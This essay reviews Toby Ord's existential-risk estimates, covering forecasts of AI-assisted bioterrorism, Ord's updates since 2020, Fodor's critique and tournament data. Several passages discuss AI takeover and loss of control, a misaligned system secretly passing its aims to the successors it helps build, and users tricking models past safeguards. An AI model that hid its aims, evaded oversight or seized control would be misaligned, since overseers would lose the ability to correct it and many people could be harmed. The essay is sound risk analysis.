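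The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

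The experts also thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. They estimated the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models past their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines historical cases with expert judgement to estimate the risk from lone attackers. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds an expected 12,000 deaths a year.

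The results of a laboratory trial were less alarming. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% finished the three core tasks, against 5.2% of those who also had language models, a difference that could easily be chance. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (2026), Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. Their median forecasts were 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with language models. After seeing the real figures, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The trial used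 models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

These estimates all concern epidemics far smaller than an existential catastrophe. Ord puts the death toll of Covid at more than 25 million, 250 times the threshold in the 2025 survey. The bioterrorism report's figures of 12,000 extra deaths and an extra 0.85% chance of an epidemic imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the survey's 0.3% a year held for a century, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 26%, compared with Ord's 3.3% for an existential one.

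Nobody has a reliable way to convert between estimates of smaller epidemics and estimates of existential risk. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives results from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.01% chance of one causing extinction. Biosecurity experts gave 3% and 1%. So the superforecasters expected about 1 in 80 of these catastrophes to end in extinction, and the experts about 1 in 3. A fivefold rise in smaller epidemics therefore doesn't justify multiplying Ord's 1 in 30 by five. Helping more people make influenza is also different from helping someone make a pathogen that could end civilisation, and these surveys mostly measure the first.

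Researchers have done far less work on estimating AI's effect on nuclear war. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) treats this effect as a serious danger and recommends giving leaders more time to decide, for instance by ending the policy of launching missiles on warning of an attack. On Ord's figures, AI would have to make nuclear war far more dangerous to change his total risk much. Doubling his estimate for nuclear war adds 0.1 percentage points to the total, while doubling his estimate for engineered pandemics adds about 3.

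### Counting an AI-assisted pandemic once

Suppose a cult uses a language model to design a pathogen that destroys civilisation. Someone estimating AI risk might count this as misuse of AI, and someone estimating pandemic risk might count it as an engineered pandemic. If the scenario has a 1% chance, the sum of their estimates will be one percentage point too high when both include it and one point too low when neither does.

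Forecasters disagree about where such cases belong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two people could therefore expect the same futures and still attribute very different shares of the risk to AI.

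The solution is to decide in advance how to classify mixed cases. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* does this for catastrophes involving AI systems that match human abilities in all areas. Assuming someone builds such a system by 2070, the paper estimates a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it and a 6.0% chance from other AI-related causes, including pandemics and nuclear wars that AI makes worse. If an AI system that is out of control helps cause a nuclear war, the paper counts the case only as loss of control.

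The same rule works for Ord's table. A catastrophe belongs in the AI row if it is caused by an AI system that humans have lost control of, whatever weapon the system uses. Any other catastrophe belongs in the row for the weapon or the outcome, however much AI helped.

| What happens | Row |
|---|---|
| An AI system beyond human control releases a pathogen | Unaligned AI |
| A cult designs a pathogen with a chatbot and releases it | Engineered pandemics |
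| A faulty AI warning system leads a government to launch its missiles | Nuclear war |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule forever | Other anthropogenic risks |

As Aird complained, it is unclear how much deliberate misuse Ord's AI row includes, so Ord may not have sorted his estimates this way. Anyone using the rule should therefore make new estimates for the rows rather than relabel his.

AI's contribution as a risk factor is then a separate figure that should not be added to the table. Suppose one percentage point of the 3.3% risk from engineered pandemics and half of the 0.1% risk from nuclear war depend on help from AI. Removing AI would then lower the combined risk from all three by 10.7 points, more than the 10% in AI's own row, but the combined risk with AI would still be 13.1%. AI could also be a security factor. If it also prevented pandemics that would otherwise add two points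 to the risk, for example by speeding up vaccines, removing it would lower the combined risk by only 8.7 points.

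## Revising the figures since 2020

Ord has not published a new version of his table. The closest he has come is his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, in which he discussed how four of the risks had changed since he finished the book. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear overall direction. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

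In the talk, Ord distinguishes causal changes, in which the risk itself changes, from evidential changes, in which people come to understand the risk better. Countries make a causal change when they cut their emissions, which lowers the danger from climate change. If scientists discover that the climate is less sensitive to carbon than they feared, the change is evidential, because the danger was always lower than they had estimated.

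Ord's 1 in 6 already assumes that humanity will respond to these threats, so a new treaty or safety institute should lower the figure only if it goes beyond the response he expected in 2020. A weaker response than he expected should raise it.

### Climate change and nuclear war

Ord's case for lower climate risk includes one change in the world and one in the evidence. Climate scientists had described future emissions with four standard pathways, and many of the direst predictions used the highest. Emissions are now heading for somewhere between the two lowest, partly because people acted to reduce them. The new evidence concerns climate sensitivity, which is roughly how far the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance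 of a higher value. It has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C and judged it 95% likely that the true value is below 5°C. This lowers the existential risk because most of that risk came from the extremes.

Ord soon softened this verdict. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the IPCC now also expects serious harm at lower temperatures than before, about a degree lower in some categories. The commenter still thought the good news probably outweighed the bad. Ord hadn't seen the change. He agreed that it looked like a serious negative update and said "mixed" might be a better summary for climate.

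His case on nuclear war has held up better. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to fighting each other than anyone had anticipated when he was writing. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, could not be extended again and expired in February 2026 with no successor in force.

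Ord expected nuclear stockpiles to grow after decades of decline, which matters because his low estimate of nuclear risk relied partly on the size of existing arsenals. Tension with Russia raises his 5% chance of all-out war, and larger arsenals raise his 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Doubling both would raise the combined risk from 0.1% to 0.4%.

### Pandemics and AI

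Covid was far from an existential catastrophe, but it tested how humanity responds to a global threat. Countries pulled together for a few months and then split along familiar political lines. Ord had thought very highly of the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control, but both disappointed him. Biosecurity experts had expected a burst of panicked spending followed by neglect, but the burst never came. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous continued much as before, even though credible investigations were about evenly split on whether a laboratory leak had started the pandemic.

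Technology did better than institutions. Experts had expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Ord was also excited about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a new pathogen in waste water before anyone had symptoms, and about cleaning indoor air with filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. These defences work against engineered diseases as well as natural ones. He weighed them against the help that language models might give to bioterrorists.

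The weak response to Covid is relevant to Ord's total risk estimate as well as his pandemic estimate. His total of 1 in 6 is half his business-as-usual estimate, largely because he expected near misses to provoke action. Covid killed millions of people but provoked rather little action. This is only one case, and a pandemic that clearly threatened everyone might have a different effect, but it counts against halving the estimate. Ord doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

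On AI, Ord called the effects of language models mixed, the race between companies bad and the growth of government interest good. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that were trained to beat an opponent and had no information about human values. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, in much of which people judge one another's behaviour. Ord said the difficulty had moved from teaching machines about ethics to making them care about ethics.

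Two of his other reassuring points now look weaker. He said language models were not inherently agents, so the takeover scenario in his book did not directly apply, though he added that people would probably be able to build agents out of them. Companies now do so routinely. He also suggested that models trained on human text might level off near human ability unless someone found a new approach. Developers have since found one in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Ord told Wiblin that July that he found the result impressive because mathematicians had spent time on the problem without solving it. The progress he saw in governance has also been partly reversed. He listed President Biden's executive order on AI safety among the good signs, but President Trump revoked it in January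 2025.

None of this shows that the AI risk is above 10%, because a capable agent may still do what people want. But anyone who lowered their estimate in 2024 because models were passive or seemed likely to plateau should now reverse that change.

### Ord's statements in 2026

In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one. He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrower range.

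Ord has not spelled out how this forecast affects the table. He got his original 1 in 10 by multiplying a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance of losing control of it. The new forecast implies a nearly 90% chance that such AI arrives by 2120, the end of his original window. If the 20% still held, the AI figure in the table would rise to about 18%. To keep it at 10%, the chance of losing control would have to fall to about 11%.

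Ord's other recent remarks give reasons to raise or lower that second number. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He thinks a runaway intelligence explosion is credible, but that this process probably won't cause one. In the older picture, a program might improve itself a thousand times in a day, leaving people no real chance to intervene. Today's companies use AI alongside human researchers, who can watch what happens and correct mistakes, and Ord said this looks "somewhat safer". He also called it a gift that current models mostly reason in readable English.

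But he listed four ways in which self-improvement could still add danger:

- It could speed up AI capabilities more than the research needed to control them.
- A misaligned system could secretly pass on its aims to the successors it helps to build.
- Society could skip the intermediate versions of the technology from which it would normally learn.
- The first company to go through the process could gain an enormous lead, which encourages racing and concentrates power.

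Ord remains hopeful that people will act once they can see the danger. He told Wiblin that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because leaders who believed their children might die would want a deal. He compared this to early 2020, when he followed the data closely but saw what Covid would do only about two weeks before everyone else. People recognised that danger quickly, but Ord's account of what followed is less encouraging about how long they stay united.

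Ord did not update his 1 in 10 estimate in the interview. He mentioned a 1% chance of human extinction from AI only to illustrate the stakes: even at 1%, the expected death toll among people alive today would be 80 million, more than in the Second World War.

### Which revisions change the total

Treating all of Ord's rows as independent gives a total of 17.8%. Each line of the table below changes one of those rows, except the last, which changes two.

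| Change to Ord's 2020 figures | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8% |
| Climate change falls to zero | 17.8% |
| Nuclear war rises fourfold, to 0.4% | 18.1% |
| Nuclear war rises tenfold, to 1% | 18.6% |
| Engineered pandemics triple, to 10% | 23.5% |
| AI falls to 1% | 9.6% |
| AI rises to 18% | 25.1% |
| AI rises to 30% | 36% |
| AI at 0.05% and engineered pandemics at 0.0002% | 5.6% |

In 2024 Ord said clearly whether the risks from climate change and nuclear war had risen or fallen, but these two risks barely affect the total. Removing climate change altogether would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Ord could therefore be right about every development in climate policy and arms control since 2020 and still have no reason to change his total estimate of 1 in 6. A modest change in his estimate for AI would matter far more, but he found the evidence on AI the hardest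 to interpret.

If the danger were spread evenly over the century, surviving the first six years would also reduce the risk to 16.9% for the remaining 94. But Ord expects most of the danger to come from technologies that are still maturing, so the true reduction should be smaller.

### Fodor's much lower estimates

The last line of the table uses James Fodor's figures. Fodor argues that Ord greatly overestimates both of his largest named risks and breaks each into steps to show why. He asks readers not to take the numbers very seriously and offers them mainly to show how far he disagrees with Ord.

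For an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, he says, five things must happen:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

The first number is the chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible. Fodor doubts that it is, because the deadliest disease he knows of that spreads readily between people, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of those infected, and a germ that kills quickly has less time to spread. The remaining numbers are the chances that people become able to make such a pathogen this century, that somebody makes and releases it, that public health measures fail in every major country, and that medicine fails too. He points out that the makers would probably need to test it on large numbers of people without the authorities noticing. The spread of biotechnology also helps the many people working on cures as well as the few who want to kill.

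The result is 2 in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure, although Fodor is estimating only extinction. His last two numbers are probably the weakest. Each should be the chance of failure *given* that someone has already built and released a pathogen able to kill everyone. Its maker would presumably have designed it to get past quarantines and vaccines, so a 10% chance of failure at each stage looks low.

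Fodor's estimate for AI has four steps:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Fodor agrees with Ord that AI able to outperform humans at essentially everything has about a 50% chance of arriving within the century, and disagrees only about what would happen next. He thinks such a system is unlikely to gain the power to take over, unlikely to have a reason to, and unlikely to keep control permanently. He argues that power depends on loyalty and cooperation as well as intelligence, and that Hitler and Stalin rose by capturing existing institutions rather than by being the cleverest people. An AI might settle for a good enough result instead of maximising some goal. Its values might also change over time, so even a bad outcome need not last.

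These are reasonable doubts, but the calculation divides the risk by ten for each one. If "unlikely" meant 30% instead of 10%, the same argument would give 1.35%, 27 times as high. The steps also share causes. A system skilled enough to overcome every human institution would probably be good at staying in power, so 10% seems low for the last step. An advantage of Fodor's method is that readers can see where they disagree with it.

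Accepting both of Fodor's estimates still leaves a total of 5.6%, because Ord's figures for unforeseen and other anthropogenic risks are unchanged. Setting those to zero as well lowers the total to 0.4%. A thorough sceptic about *The Precipice* therefore has to argue against these catch-all categories, which Fodor's essay does not dispute.

At the other extreme, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving gives no date for that figure, so it isn't directly comparable with those in Ord's table. If it applied to Ord's period, the total risk would be 54%.

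### The forecasting tournament

Individual guesses range so widely that it helps to ask many people the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on existential risk and related subjects. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. The institute wanted to see whether debate would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but it mostly didn't.

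| Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| From nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| From engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| From any cause | 1% | 6% |

Specialists in each subject supplied the expert figure for that risk, while all the experts contributed to the expert total. Both groups gave totals well below Ord's 1 in 6, but they were answering a narrower question. The tournament defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000, which excluded permanent dystopias and most collapses, and it covered a period 20 years shorter than Ord's. Still, the experts' estimate for extinction from nuclear war alone was more than five times Ord's estimate for all kinds of nuclear existential catastrophe.

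The medians for the three separate risks add up to 0.46% for superforecasters and 4.55% for experts, in each case less than the group's median for total risk. Part of the gap could come from causes missing from this table, but the medians need not add up to the median total even when the list is complete. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction, a second gives pandemics 3%, and a third gives nuclear war 3%, with each giving every other cause zero. Each forecaster's total is 3%, so the median total is 3%. But two of the three forecasters give each separate risk zero, so the median for each risk is zero, and so is the sum of the medians. With other patterns of disagreement, the sum of the medians can be higher than the median total.

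The estimates in Ord's table are all his own, so adding or multiplying them makes sense. Adding or multiplying a panel's medians can produce a total that nobody on the panel believes. Averages avoid this problem for simple addition. In the example, each risk averages 1% and the three sum to 3%. But a few extreme answers can dominate an average.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across all short-range questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters did not share a consistent view on long-term risk. The underestimates of AI progress are a reason to distrust the lowest estimates of AI risk, though forecasters can be wrong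 about the pace of progress and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

### Whether anyone can check a figure like 1 in 6

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, an article by a data scientist for The Conversation, objects to putting numbers on such risks. Anyone can test a weather forecaster's 1 in 6 chance of rain by collecting many such forecasts and checking whether it rained after about a sixth of them. An estimate of human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction would happen only once and leave nobody to check. The article allows that Ord's numbers may be useful for ranking risks, with AI above climate change and climate change above asteroids, but finds no basis for treating their values as accurate. It drily concludes that 1 in 6 has about the right psychological impact.

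The objection is correct that Ord's estimate is hard to check directly. He gave humanity a 5 in 6 chance of reaching 2120 without an existential catastrophe, while a sceptic who put the risk at 1% would give it a 99% chance. Survival to 2120 would therefore be only weak evidence for the sceptic, favouring that view by a factor of about 1.2.

However, a ranking is not an adequate substitute for numerical estimates, because it doesn't show whether the greatest danger on the list has a probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. People need to know that before deciding how much to spend on it, which is why Ord gave numbers instead of words like "serious". Declining to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement either, since a government that spends nothing on a threat is acting as if the risk were negligible.

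Fodor's complaint is more practical. Ord says in the book that his estimates draw on more than the arguments in its chapters, and Fodor replies that this leaves critics with nothing to examine. The remedy is to divide an estimate into parts, some of which events can test within a few years. Ord's estimate for AI, for example, has two parts. His median date for its arrival is 2038, which can begin to look wrong within a working lifetime. There is no comparable record for the 20% chance of losing control, and most of the disagreement between Ord and Fodor is about that number.
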